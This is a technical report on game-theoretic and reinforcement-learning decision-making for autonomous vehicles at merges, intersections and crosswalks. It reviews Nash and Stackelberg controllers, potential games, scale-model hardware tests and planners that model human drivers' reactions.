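# Reinforcement learning and game theory for merging, crossing intersections and yielding in autonomous vehicles

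## Who goes first: the problem and the basic concepts

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck whose software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Most of the time it holds a lane, keeps its distance from the car in front and stops at red lights, which takes little negotiation. Driving is harder when two road users want the same few metres of road at about the same time and one has to let the other through. This happens often, because autonomous vehicles drive in mixed traffic, meaning traffic shared with human drivers, and because pedestrians cross in front of them.

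Engineers handle this in two broad ways. The vehicle can repeatedly solve a game or an optimisation problem while it drives, or it can follow a decision rule trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. This training usually takes place in a simulator, often with many learning vehicles at once. Some systems combine the two approaches, so engineers often have to decide how much to compute before the drive and how much during it.

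### Three places where a car can get stuck

A car on a highway on-ramp has to join a faster lane before its own lane runs out. Lin and Tian (2025) write in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that this is difficult because the length of the ramp leaves little time to decide and the merging car cannot see whether the driver in the main lane is willing to make room. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *California Driver's Handbook*, the merging driver yields to traffic already in the lanes. Drivers in those lanes don't have to open a gap, so in dense rush-hour traffic a car that waits for one may run out of ramp.

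The law also sets an order at intersections whose signals have failed. Under section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, drivers must stop and may then proceed with caution when it is safe. When two vehicles enter from different highways at the same time, the driver on the left normally yields to the vehicle on the right. If four arrive together, one on each approach, every driver has someone on the right, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first. Drivers then settle the order by creeping forward or hesitating, which Lin and Tian list among the signals that are hard for an autonomous vehicle to interpret.

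Pedestrians have the right of way at marked and unmarked crosswalks. The California DMV advises drivers that a pedestrian who makes eye contact is ready to cross, but a driverless car cannot return eye contact. Some people at the kerb step out, some wait to see whether the car slows, and some wave it through.

What other road users do depends on what the autonomous car does. The obvious software design, predict-then-plan, leaves this out. It forecasts where everyone else will be over the next few seconds, treats the forecasts as moving obstacles, and finds a path that avoids them. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) gives an example in which an autonomous car is stopped at a junction, waiting to join a road on which another vehicle approaches at high speed. If the planner assumes that the other vehicle will hold its speed, the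 car waits and pulls in behind it. In dense traffic, it could wait indefinitely. If the planner instead models the other driver as someone who slows for a car pulling out, the car goes first. A limit on how much braking the planner can count on from the other driver keeps the car from forcing its way in.

Roboticists encountered the same failure among pedestrians and call it the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complicated enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or swerves unnecessarily. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) tested planners that assume people will cooperate to avoid a collision. Over 488 runs, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely, at densities near 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than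 three times as often. According to *Frozone* (2020), the earliest work on freezing had already shown that even perfect prediction of pedestrians' paths does not help unless the planner models cooperation. People make room for someone who moves towards them, and a forecast that leaves out the robot does not include those gaps.

For cars, *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) measured in simulation how much freezing harms performance. The study tested several planners that shared a learned traffic predictor and a form of model predictive control, a method that plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. One variant predicted first and planned second. The study's own planner samples many candidate manoeuvres, generates several possible reactions of the surrounding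 cars to each, and favours manoeuvres with low expected cost and low collision risk. It will edge towards a lane when this should reveal whether the neighbouring car means to yield, because knowing this narrows the range of possible futures and lowers the estimated risk.

This planner completed 75% of merges into an occupied neighbouring lane, and the predict-then-plan variant completed 37.5%. On left turns across oncoming traffic, predict-then-plan deadlocked in 15% of runs and this planner in 5%. With only 20 runs per scenario, that is three deadlocks against one. Twenty runs cannot produce 37.5%, so some merge runs were presumably left out of the count. The direction of the differences fits the freezing argument, but their size is less certain.

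### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is a way of learning by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts step by step with an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a merging car might consist of its own speed, the length of ramp left, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The agent takes an action, such as braking or accelerating. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The agent rarely observes the whole state, because the state includes other drivers' intentions, which sensors cannot measure.

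The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, not just at the next step. The usual measure is the discounted return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The choice of $\gamma$ can change how a car drives. Suppose that a car earns 10 for merging, loses 1 for each second of waiting and loses 100 for a crash. A tight gap is open now, with a 5% chance of a collision, and a safe one will open in five seconds. Taking the tight gap is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Waiting is worth about 1.8 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 per second, and about 4.6 if it is 0.99. The impatient car gambles and the patient one (just barely) waits, though both have the same rewards and the same view of the road.

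### Games and equilibria

In that example the gaps open by themselves. On a real ramp another driver opens them or doesn't, for reasons of their own, and game theory is the standard tool for that situation. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's best response is the action that serves that player best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium every player's action is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by switching alone. Writing $a_i^*$ for player $i$'s equilibrium action, $a_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, the condition is

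$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } a_i.$$

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the players move in order. The leader chooses first, anticipating the follower's best response, and the follower then plays that response.

In some games, one action is best whatever the others do, so none of this is needed. Lin and Tian call such dominant strategies rare in realistic traffic, although their example of a merge has one. Vehicle A scores 2 or 5 by yielding and 1 or 3 by accelerating, depending on what vehicle B does, so A should yield either way. They also distinguish cooperative games, in which vehicles coordinate for a shared result, from non-cooperative ones. Connected vehicles, which exchange data by radio, can play a cooperative game and agree on an order, but an autonomous vehicle usually can't do this with a human driver.

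### Two cars at a junction

Two cars, A and B, reach a junction together, and each can go or yield. The table gives the cost to each car, with A's first, and lower is better. We can read the costs as seconds of delay, with a collision counted as 100.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 2 |
| **A yields** | 2, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A goes and B yields, neither car can lower its cost by changing only its own action. A's cost would rise from 0 to 4 if it also yielded, and B's would rise from 2 to 100 if it also went. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which B goes and A yields. Both are called pure equilibria because neither car randomises. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either car could cut its cost from 4 to 0 by going.

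There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each car goes with probability $p$. A car will randomise only if going and yielding have the same expected cost. Going has an expected cost of $100p$ and yielding has one of $2p + 4(1-p)$, so $p = 4/102$, or about 3.9%. Both cars then yield about 92% of the time and both go about 0.15% of the time, or roughly one encounter in 650. Each car's expected cost is 3.92, which is worse than the cost of 2 for yielding while the other car goes. Raising the collision cost to 1,000 makes crashes rarer, but both cars then yield about 99% of the time.

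The same arithmetic reproduces the freezing problem. A car does best to yield if it estimates more than a 3.9% chance that the other will go. If A's predictor estimates 5%, A waits, and if B runs the same software, B waits too. Each car responds correctly to its forecast, but both forecasts are wrong because neither car goes.

An agreed order of play removes the ambiguity. Suppose A leads. If A goes, B's best response is to yield, and A's cost is 0. If A yields, B's best response is to go, and A's cost is 2. So A goes and B yields. If B leads, the result is the other pure equilibrium. Right-of-way rules play a similar role for human drivers, since "first to arrive" or "the car on the right" determines who leads. The costs can also be designed to form a potential game, in which one shared function tracks every player's incentives and minimising it gives an equilibrium.

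The order helps only if both cars accept it. If A and B each believe they are the leader, both go and each loses 100. Mustafa and colleagues saw this kind of error in their ramp merges. Three of their variants predicted how other cars would react to the vehicle's own plan but handled uncertainty about those reactions more crudely than the full planner. These variants overestimated how readily approaching cars would make room, and they collided in 15 to 25% of runs. The full planner had no collisions in its 20 runs. Human drivers may not play the follower's best response, so some planners use models of how people actually drive.

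### Several learners at once

When only one car is learning, it can try the same gap a thousand times in a simulator and its estimate of the result settles, because the traffic responds by the same rules throughout. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time, and each one's environment includes all the others. Each agent's environment therefore changes as the others' policies change, a problem called non-stationarity. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys the learning problems this causes.

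The two cars at the junction show how learning can fail. Suppose both start by yielding, and after every round each switches to the best response to the other's last action. The best response to a car that yields is to go, so in the second round both go and each incurs a cost of 100. The best response to a car that goes is to yield, so in the third round both yield. They alternate forever at an average cost of 52 a round and never reach either pure equilibrium, even though they would reach one if only one car switched.

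Real algorithms adjust gradually and with some randomness, which usually breaks such a regular cycle, but each car must still learn while the others change. What a car learned about going when the others were timid is wrong once they become bold, so its stored experience becomes outdated. Convergence proofs for single-agent methods generally assume a fixed environment, so they no longer apply. Even when learning settles, chance events early in training may determine which equilibrium it reaches, and a car that has learned to expect others to yield may meet drivers who don't. Each extra vehicle adds another changing behavior to learn and multiplies the number of joint actions, which reaches 59,049 for ten cars with three actions each.

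### Two meanings of "offline" and "online"

"Online" and "offline" each have two meanings in this literature, and it is not always clear which one a paper is using. Murphy's overview uses both. When it discusses planning, "online" means at the moment of decision and "offline" means in the background, ahead of time. When it discusses learning, "offline" means from a fixed set of recorded data and "online" means by interaction. A policy trained by driving in a simulator before the car goes on the road is therefore online in the second sense, because it learned by interaction, and offline in the first, because the learning happened ahead of time.

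In this report, "pretraining" means all learning done before the vehicle drives, whatever its source. "Offline reinforcement learning" means learning from recordings only. "Online fine-tuning" means further training of a pretrained policy by interaction, usually still in a simulator. "Online optimisation" means computing the next action while the vehicle is driving, either on the vehicle or at the roadside.

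Recordings show real people, but those people never react to what a new policy does. A policy trained on recordings therefore cannot find out what would have happened if it had gone instead of yielding, which is why offline algorithms typically keep the policy close to the recorded actions. A simulator can test both choices repeatedly without crashes harming anyone, but its results are only as reliable as its simulated drivers are realistic.

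A pretrained policy needs little computation on the road but is limited to what its training covered. Online optimisation plans for the current scene, but it has to finish in a fraction of a second. Mustafa and colleagues note that the computation needed to find an equilibrium grows rapidly with the number of road users, until it becomes intractable in dense traffic, and that human drivers often break the equilibrium's assumption of rational play. Their own planner combines the two approaches, using a predictor trained on recorded traffic before the drive and a search over manoeuvres during it.

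## Nash and Stackelberg controllers on scale-model cars at an intersection

A game-theoretic controller is useful on a vehicle only if it computes its answer in time and the other car behaves as its model predicts. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, examined both conditions with one-tenth-scale cars. Each car, a Quanser QCar 2, has a camera, a laser scanner, wheel encoders, an inertial sensor and an Nvidia processor that runs the controller. Two cars approach an intersection on fixed straight paths, so each controller decides only how hard to accelerate or brake. They ran the controllers in a MATLAB simulation, then in Quanser's virtual environment to catch interface errors, and finally on the physical cars.

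### The model and the cost

The controller describes each car by two numbers, its speed $v$ and its remaining distance $d$ to the centre of the intersection:

$$v(t+1) = \max(v(t) + u\,\Delta t,\ 0), \qquad d(t+1) = d(t) - v(t+1)\,\Delta t.$$

Here $u$ is the acceleration, $\Delta t$ is 0.1 seconds, and the maximum keeps the car from reversing. The controller picks $u$ from a finite set and predicts each car's motion with its acceleration held constant for 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. A car starting from rest covers $1.2u$ metres in that time. In most of the hardware runs the cars started 1 metre from the centre, so the controller predicts that a stationary car will reach the centre only if $u$ is above about 0.83 m/s².

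Holding the acceleration constant is crude, but it keeps the search small. Kataria and colleagues do not state how many accelerations their set contains. *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study involving one of the same researchers, used seven, from −3 to 3 m/s² in steps of 1. If a car could choose any of the seven at each of 15 time steps, it would have about 4.7 trillion possible plans. Kataria and colleagues' controller compensates for holding the acceleration constant by solving the game again 100 times a second from the latest positions and speeds.

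Each car's cost has three parts:

$$J_i = \theta_1 \sum \left(\frac{v_i - v_{\text{desired}}}{v_{\text{desired}}}\right)^2 + \theta_2 \sum u_i^2 + \theta_3 \sum \left[\tanh\big(\beta(d_{\text{safe}} - D)\big) + 1\right].$$

Each sum runs over the 15 steps, and $D$ is the predicted distance between the two cars' centres. The first part penalises driving faster or slower than desired, and the second penalises hard braking or acceleration. The bracket in the third part is close to 2 when the cars are nearer than $d_{\text{safe}}$ and close to 0 when they are farther apart, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly it switches. The weights $\theta$ set the trade-off between delaying the car and avoiding a close pass.

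### Potential games

In a general game, a pure Nash equilibrium may not exist, and a search for one may cycle without converging. Potential games avoid both problems because, when only one player changes its action, their shared function $F$ changes by exactly as much as that player's cost.

The cost above has such a function. Write $S_A(a)$ for car A's speed and effort cost when it chooses acceleration $a$, $S_B(b)$ for car B's, and $C(a,b)$ for the proximity cost. The proximity cost is the same for both cars, because A is as far from B as B is from A. Define

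$$F(a,b) = S_A(a) + S_B(b) + C(a,b).$$

If A switches from $a$ to $a'$ while B keeps $b$, then $S_B$ does not change, so

$$J_A(a',b) - J_A(a,b) = S_A(a') - S_A(a) + C(a',b) - C(a,b) = F(a',b) - F(a,b).$$

The same holds for B. Now take the pair of accelerations with the smallest $F$. If either car could lower its own cost by switching alone, the switch would also lower $F$, and $F$ has no lower value. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium. A finite set of pairs always has a smallest $F$, so an equilibrium always exists. Liu and colleagues prove this for any number of cars, provided that each car's cost consists of its own terms plus symmetric terms for each pair. (Kataria and colleagues print $F$ without the three weights. The argument needs them there, unless all three are equal.)

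If drivers' interests are not symmetric, there may be no pure equilibrium. For example, when one driver wants to be in the same lane as another who wants to get away, the two can chase each other between lanes forever. Assuming symmetry is reasonable at an intersection because drivers share an interest in avoiding collisions.

A potential game can still have several equilibria. In the two-car junction from the previous section, $F$ is 98 if both cars go, 4 if both yield and 0 for either order, so "A first" and "B first" tie for the minimum. Liu and colleagues recommend the equilibrium with the smallest $F$ as the considerate choice, because $F$ includes every car's costs. $F$ is not quite the total cost, because it counts each close pass once, while the sum of the cars' costs counts it twice.

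The choice of equilibrium affected safety in their simulations of 5,000 randomly arranged intersections with five cars, four of which held constant speeds and ignored the game. The autonomous car had no collisions when it minimised $F$, but 61 when it let each player in turn switch to a best response until none could do better by switching. This procedure always converges in a finite potential game, because every switch lowers $F$, but it can stop at any equilibrium, including a poor one.

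### The two searches

The scale-model cars find the smallest $F$ by trying everything. At each control step, a car running the Nash controller does the following:

1. It takes one of its own candidate accelerations and pairs it with one of the other car's.
2. It predicts both cars' motion over 1.5 seconds and computes $F$.
3. If this $F$ is lower than the lowest so far, it stores the value and its own acceleration.
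4. After trying all pairs, it applies the stored acceleration, and the search restarts at the next step.

The car computes equilibrium strategies for both cars but never tells the other car what it has chosen. It relies on the other car to follow the strategy computed for it.

The Stackelberg controller also goes through all the pairs, but in a nested search. For each acceleration the leader might choose, it finds the reply with the lowest cost to the follower and computes the leader's cost given that reply. It then selects the leader's acceleration with the lowest cost to the leader. A car in the leader's role applies that acceleration, and a car in the follower's role applies the reply. The researchers set the role as an input of 1 or 0 before the run, and the search does not check that the other car has the opposite setting.

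A leader does not always go first. If the follower is already moving fast, its best response to a leader that goes may be to keep going too, and the proximity cost then penalizes the leader for going. In simulation, a leader that started from rest averaged 0.375 m/s when the follower also started from rest, but only 0.199 m/s when the follower was already travelling at 0.3 m/s, which suggests that the leader gave way in the second case.

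### What the cars did

The table lists the main hardware runs and the longest time that any one decision took.

| Set-up | Outcome | Longest computation |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal distances | Both stop and stay stopped | 0.11 ms |
| Nash, one car 1.2 m away and the other 1.0 m | One passes, then the other | 0.13 ms |
| One leader, one follower, equal distances | Leader goes, follower yields | 0.76 ms |
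| Two leaders | Collision | 0.70 ms |
| Two followers | Both wait | 0.70 ms |

The controller has 10 ms for each decision, and the slowest computation took 0.7619 ms, less than 8% of that. On average, the Nash search took about 0.04 ms and the Stackelberg search about 0.28 ms. These times exclude the first two seconds of each run, while the software is starting up.

In the Nash controller's standstill, each car yields to the other, likely because of how the search works. If "A goes, B waits" minimizes $F$, then by symmetry "A waits, B goes" does too. The search keeps the first minimum it finds, and each car tries its own accelerations in the same order. If that order begins with braking, each car chooses the plan in which it waits and the other goes. Alternatively, looking 1.5 seconds ahead may not be far enough to capture the benefit of going, in which case stopping together really is the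 minimum. In both cases the cars stay stopped because the penalty for waiting does not grow with the time already spent waiting. Sensor errors and actuator delays on the physical cars did not break the standstill.

Liu and colleagues anticipated this in 2022 and added a small random term to each car's cost so that identical cars would not get stuck. The scale-model cost has no such term. Instead, different starting positions kept the cars from getting stuck in the hardware runs, and different starting speeds did so in simulation. Real cars rarely arrive exactly level, but they can both hesitate and end up stopped at the same distance from the junction.

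Another hardware test produced this kind of standstill. The other car approached quickly and then braked. The car using the Nash controller and the Stackelberg follower stopped for it and stayed stopped after it slowed down. Only the Stackelberg leader moved off once the way was clear.

### Did the two simulated leaders miss each other?

Kataria and colleagues report that when both cars acted as leaders, they avoided a collision in the MATLAB simulation because one car yielded, but the same set-up led to a collision on the physical cars. They attribute the difference to noisy estimates of the physical cars' position and speed, and conclude that safety in simulation may not carry over to hardware.

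Their own simulation results make this doubtful. In the run with two leaders, the smallest distance between the cars' centres was 0.023 metres (2.3 cm). Quanser's *QCar 2* product page gives the car's size as 39 × 21 × 21 cm, so two cars must overlap if their centres are less than 21 cm apart, whichever way they point. In the run with consistent roles, where the follower yielded, the smallest distance was 1.262 metres.

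Two cars driving straight through the centre at the same moment would also produce about this number. At 0.4 m/s, the speed used in several of the simulated runs, a car moves 4 cm in each 0.1-second step, so at some step it is within 2 cm of the centre. Two such cars on perpendicular paths would then be at most 2.8 cm apart. The car under test averaged 0.375 m/s, the same as when its opponent yielded, so it evidently did not slow down. The simulation treats the cars as points on lines, and its equations of motion do not prevent two points from meeting.

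The table may contain an error. If the figure is right, the simulation also had a collision that nobody counted, and the hardware crash can be explained without sensor noise. Each leader computed that it should go because the other would yield, but neither yielded. A check for overlapping car outlines would have caught this before the hardware runs.

### Agreeing on who leads

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) had described the problem six years earlier in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*. They define conflict as a lack of agreement about roles that leads the players to different pure equilibria. In their simulation, a car has to change lanes around a parked fire truck while another car occupies the next lane. When both cars chose the same equilibrium, they finished in 6.25 seconds on average if the merging car went ahead and 4.87 seconds if it went behind.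 The average was 9.89 seconds when both acted as leaders and 10.0 when both acted as followers. Failed runs were scored as 10 seconds, so conflict almost always meant failure. Even when the cars agreed, the merging car could still hit the other car if that car started ahead of it.

To remedy this, they suggest either having the cars negotiate roles beforehand or shaping the rewards so that both cars prefer the same order whoever leads. Their method for reshaping rewards, Augmented Altruism, gives each driver a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 (selfish) and 1 (selfless). Driver 1's reward becomes $r_1^* = (1-\alpha_1) r_1 + \alpha_1 r_2^*$, where $r_2^*$ is driver 2's reward after the same adjustment.

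Suppose that going first is worth 1, going second 0, and a crash or standoff less than 0. If each driver counted only the other's unadjusted reward, a driver would want to go first whenever $\alpha$ was below one half, and the two would disagree about the order for half of all possible pairs of coefficients. With the augmented version, driver 1 wants to go first when $\alpha_1 < 1/(2-\alpha_2)$, and the share of conflicting pairs falls to about 39%. In all of these remaining conflicts, both drivers want to go first. Removing the cases in which both insist on yielding avoids standoffs and saves time, but the more dangerous kind of conflict remains. The calculation assumes that each driver knows the other's coefficient, which they would have to guess on a real road.

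Other researchers have assigned the leader and follower roles by rule. In *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022), the car with the smaller TCP (presumably the time it needs to reach the point where the paths cross) leads. Such a rule needs no radio, but when the two values are nearly equal, small measurement differences can make the cars disagree about which one leads. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) assigns roles pair by pair and makes the follower more cautious: because it cannot see the leader's action before choosing its own, it picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

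In *Who Plays First?* (2024), a regulator such as an air traffic controller computes the best order of play for the whole group and broadcasts it. In one example, a jet leads, a helicopter follows and a small drone comes last. Only connected vehicles could receive such a broadcast.

### Other cars that do not play

The Nash controller also relies on the other car to play its part, but it performs better when the other car doesn't. On the scale-model cars, both controllers yielded to a car that held its speed regardless. Liu and colleagues tested this more extensively against a pretrained reinforcement learning policy and a control barrier function, which permits only actions that should keep the car within a set of safe states.

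The potential game, the control barrier function and the learned policy all avoided every collision in 5,000 simulated intersections when the other cars played the equilibrium. When the other cars held constant speeds, the potential game still had no collisions, but the control barrier function had 2,229 and the learned policy had 2,403, about 48% of runs. The learned policy took under 0.01 seconds to compute, against an average of 0.05 for the potential game, and drove at an average of 4.89 m/s, against 3.05 m/s.

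The comparison favours online optimisation, though it is somewhat unfair to the learned policy. The policy trained for 100,000 episodes, all with simulated drivers who braked or accelerated to avoid a crash and none with drivers who ignored it. Training with more varied drivers might have closed much of the gap. The game-solving car also wrongly assumed that the others were minimising their costs. It probably coped because it solved the game again every half second from the cars' actual positions, and because it drove more slowly.

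### More cars, more combinations

The searches on the scale-model cars are fast because there are only two players. With seven accelerations each, two cars have 49 combinations, three have 343, and six have 117,649, or 2,401 times as many as two. If the scale-model cars also used seven accelerations, going from two cars to six would lengthen the average Nash search from about 0.04 ms to roughly 0.1 seconds, ten times the control period, and the average Stackelberg search to nearly 0.7 seconds. Both estimates are low because each combination would also involve six trajectories and 15 pairs of cars. Choosing the best order of play would multiply the work again, since six cars can be ordered in 720 ways.

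Liu and colleagues avoided trying all 16,807 combinations for five cars by using a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidate solutions by recombining and altering them. The algorithm took 0.05 seconds on average and at most 0.10 on a laptop. But it can miss the true minimum, in which case the proof that the answer is an equilibrium no longer applies. Having the cars take turns choosing best responses was slower. With accelerations chosen from a continuous range, this method took 0.24 seconds on average and up to 0.93 seconds, which is longer than the half second between decisions.

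*Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a common shortcut in which the car plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and takes the most conservative result. With five neighbours, this reduces the number of combinations from 117,649 to 245. However, one neighbour who might not yield is enough to hold the car back, and the car ignores how its neighbours affect one another.

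In 2024, Bateman, Xin and colleagues compared the safety, travel efficiency and computing time of Nash and Stackelberg controllers at intersections. According to Kataria and colleagues, Bateman's team found that a Nash game with all the cars may be more robust than pairwise games when someone breaks the traffic rules, but takes longer to compute as players are added.

In *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, Liu and Liu (2026) reduce the computing time by spreading the work over successive decisions. The game at one moment is nearly the same as the game 0.24 seconds earlier, so the solver starts from the previous answer, shifted forward by one time step, and improves it with two or three iterations of Newton's method. Each iteration uses the slope and curvature of the potential function $F$ to estimate where the slope is zero,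 as it is at a minimum. The Newton-Kantorovich variant needs less computation because it computes the curvature once per decision and reuses it.

The solver avoids the exponential growth because it adjusts one list of accelerations instead of trying every combination. For five cars planning ten steps ahead in two directions, the list has 100 numbers. In a simulated five-car crossing, both variants were much faster than a thorough global search, and Newton-Kantorovich was the faster of the two. The timings come from a high-end desktop computer rather than a vehicle's processor.

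The method's errors, measured against the global search, were largest where accuracy matters most, near the middle of the intersection. The cars were there from about the 10th to the 40th decision, when the game was changing quickly and the previous answer was a poor starting point. The errors were small while the cars were far apart and after they had separated. Newton's method also tends to stay near its starting point, so it may keep an order of passing that no longer makes sense, for example after another car fails to yield. Liu and Liu report how far the plans were from the global search's, but not whether the errors led to closer passes or collisions.

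## Planning around how a human driver will react

The scale-model controllers could predict each other because the researchers had written the same cost function into both cars. A human driver's cost function is unknown, so a car that plans around people has to estimate it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built such a planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, and much later work starts from it. They argued that the predict-then-plan design makes a car defensive and hard for other drivers to read, and that a planner can instead use those drivers' reactions.

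Their planner learns what a human driver wants, computes how that driver would respond to a candidate plan, and looks for the plan with the best result for the car. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method and experiments in more detail. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines the method with follow-up work on telling different kinds of driver apart.

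### One optimisation inside another

Write $x_0$ for the current positions and speeds, $u_R$ for the car's steering and acceleration over the next few steps (R for robot), and $u_H$ for the human driver's. $R_R$ and $R_H$ are the rewards that each collects over those steps. The planner solves

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

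The left-hand problem is the driver's best response to the car's plan, and the right-hand problem is the car's choice of plan, given that response. The car is therefore a Stackelberg leader, as in the nested search on the scale-model cars, and the human is always the follower.

Sadigh started with a game in which neither side knows the other's reward, then simplified it. The full game takes too much computation to solve, it can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and people do not solve games in everyday tasks. In the simpler version, the driver responds to the car but does not try to influence it.

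Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the planner cannot try every pair of actions. It improves one plan step by step:

1. It takes a candidate plan and computes the driver's best response.
2. It works out how the car's reward would change if the plan changed slightly, both directly and through the driver's response.
3. It adjusts the plan in the direction that helps, and repeats.
4. The car carries out the first step and replans, as in other model predictive control.

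The difficult part is step 2, because the driver's response is itself the answer to an optimisation problem. At the driver's optimum, the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero, and it must stay zero when the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

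Suppose a driver likes to travel at 30 m/s but also likes to match the speed $r$ of a car that has just merged in front, so the reward for driving at speed $h$ is $-(h-30)^2 - 3(h-r)^2$. The second derivative with respect to $h$ is −8 and the mixed derivative with respect to $h$ and $r$ is 6, so the formula gives 0.75. This means the driver slows by 0.75 m/s for each 1 m/s that the merging car slows. The planner can calculate this response without solving the driver's problem again for every nearby plan.

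Like Liu and Liu's solver, this search tends to stay near its starting point, so it may never switch from merging behind to merging ahead.

### Learning a driver's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behavior under a given reward. Sadigh writes the driver's reward as a weighted sum, $r_H = w \cdot f$, where the weights $w$ are unknown and the features $f$ describe the distance to the road's edge, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness of other cars.

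To find them, the method assumes that drivers choose better trajectories more often, but not always:

$$P(u_H \mid x_0, w) = \frac{\exp R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)}{\int \exp R_H(x_0, u_R, \tilde u_H)\, d\tilde u_H}.$$

A trajectory with a total reward 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The method picks the reward weights that make the recorded driving most probable. Calculating that probability requires an integral over every trajectory the driver could have taken, so the method replaces the function being integrated with a simple curve around the recorded trajectory, which can be integrated exactly.

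The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed preset routes. All the learning took place before the car drove, whereas the nested optimisation runs while it drives. Learning a reward rather than a policy helps the planner predict what the driver would do in scenes that the recordings never contained, as long as the driver still cares about the same things.

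### The simulator study

Ten people with at least two years' driving experience shared a simulated road with a car controlled by the planner. They used a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. In the control runs, the autonomous car's reward was similar to the learned human reward, which favored keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental runs, Sadigh and colleagues added a term that rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the human driver.

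| Starting position | Effect added to the reward | What the car did | Test of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, adjacent lanes | Human drives slowly | Merged in front | F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| Highway, same lane, car ahead | Human moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| Intersection | Human crosses first | Backed up slightly | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

People slowed when the car merged in front of them, moved to whichever lane it left open, and crossed the intersection first much more often when it backed up. All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). People's reactions were less regular than those of a simulated driver who followed the learned reward exactly.

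Each test included well over a hundred runs but only ten people, so the results are better evidence of how reliably these drivers reacted than of how drivers in general would react. The tests also measure whether the car can produce an effect the researchers specified, not whether it merges faster or more safely. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues do report that a car planning this way is more efficient than one that treats the human as a moving obstacle.

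The intersection result is the most relevant to mutual yielding. Sadigh and colleagues describe a four-way stop where the car backs up, expecting the human to proceed. Nobody programmed this as a signal. The learned reward probably penalises being close to another car, so backing up makes crossing more attractive to the human. This breaks the standoff without radio communication, but only works if the space behind the car is empty.

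### Probing an unfamiliar driver

One learned reward cannot describe every driver, since a distracted driver may not brake for a merging car. In the follow-up work, the planner therefore estimates the probability that the driver is attentive or distracted and updates it based on what the driver does. The planner's reward also includes a bonus for actions that should reduce its uncertainty about the driver's type.

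The bonus matters because ordinary driving reveals little about a driver's type. Suppose the planner gives each type a probability of 50%. If the car stays in its lane, both types carry on as before, so the estimate stays at 50%. Suppose instead that the car nudges towards the driver's lane, and that this makes an attentive driver brake 80% of the time and a distracted one 20%. If the driver brakes, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 80%.

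Eight people took part in a second simulator study, driving attentively in some runs and playing a game on a phone in others. To probe their attention, the autonomous car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them, or crept forward at an intersection. Across all runs, the planner's estimated probability that the driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Its estimates were more accurate when it probed than when it only watched. The car also retreated when the driver's reaction suggested distraction, even reversing at the intersection to make room.

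Sadigh created the distracted driver type by hand, lowering the weight on avoiding collisions, so the study does not show that real drivers fall neatly into two groups. In some experiments, the car's basic reward also let it come dangerously close to the human's car, or even collide with it, while probing.

### Does the driver know the plan?

The inner optimisation assumes that the driver knows the car's actual plan, which no real driver does. In Sadigh's more general formulation, the driver guesses the plan from what the car has done so far, and the planner assumes that the guess is right. Sadigh argues that the plan covers a short time, over which people can extrapolate. The planner also replans at every step, so it soon takes account of a wrong prediction.

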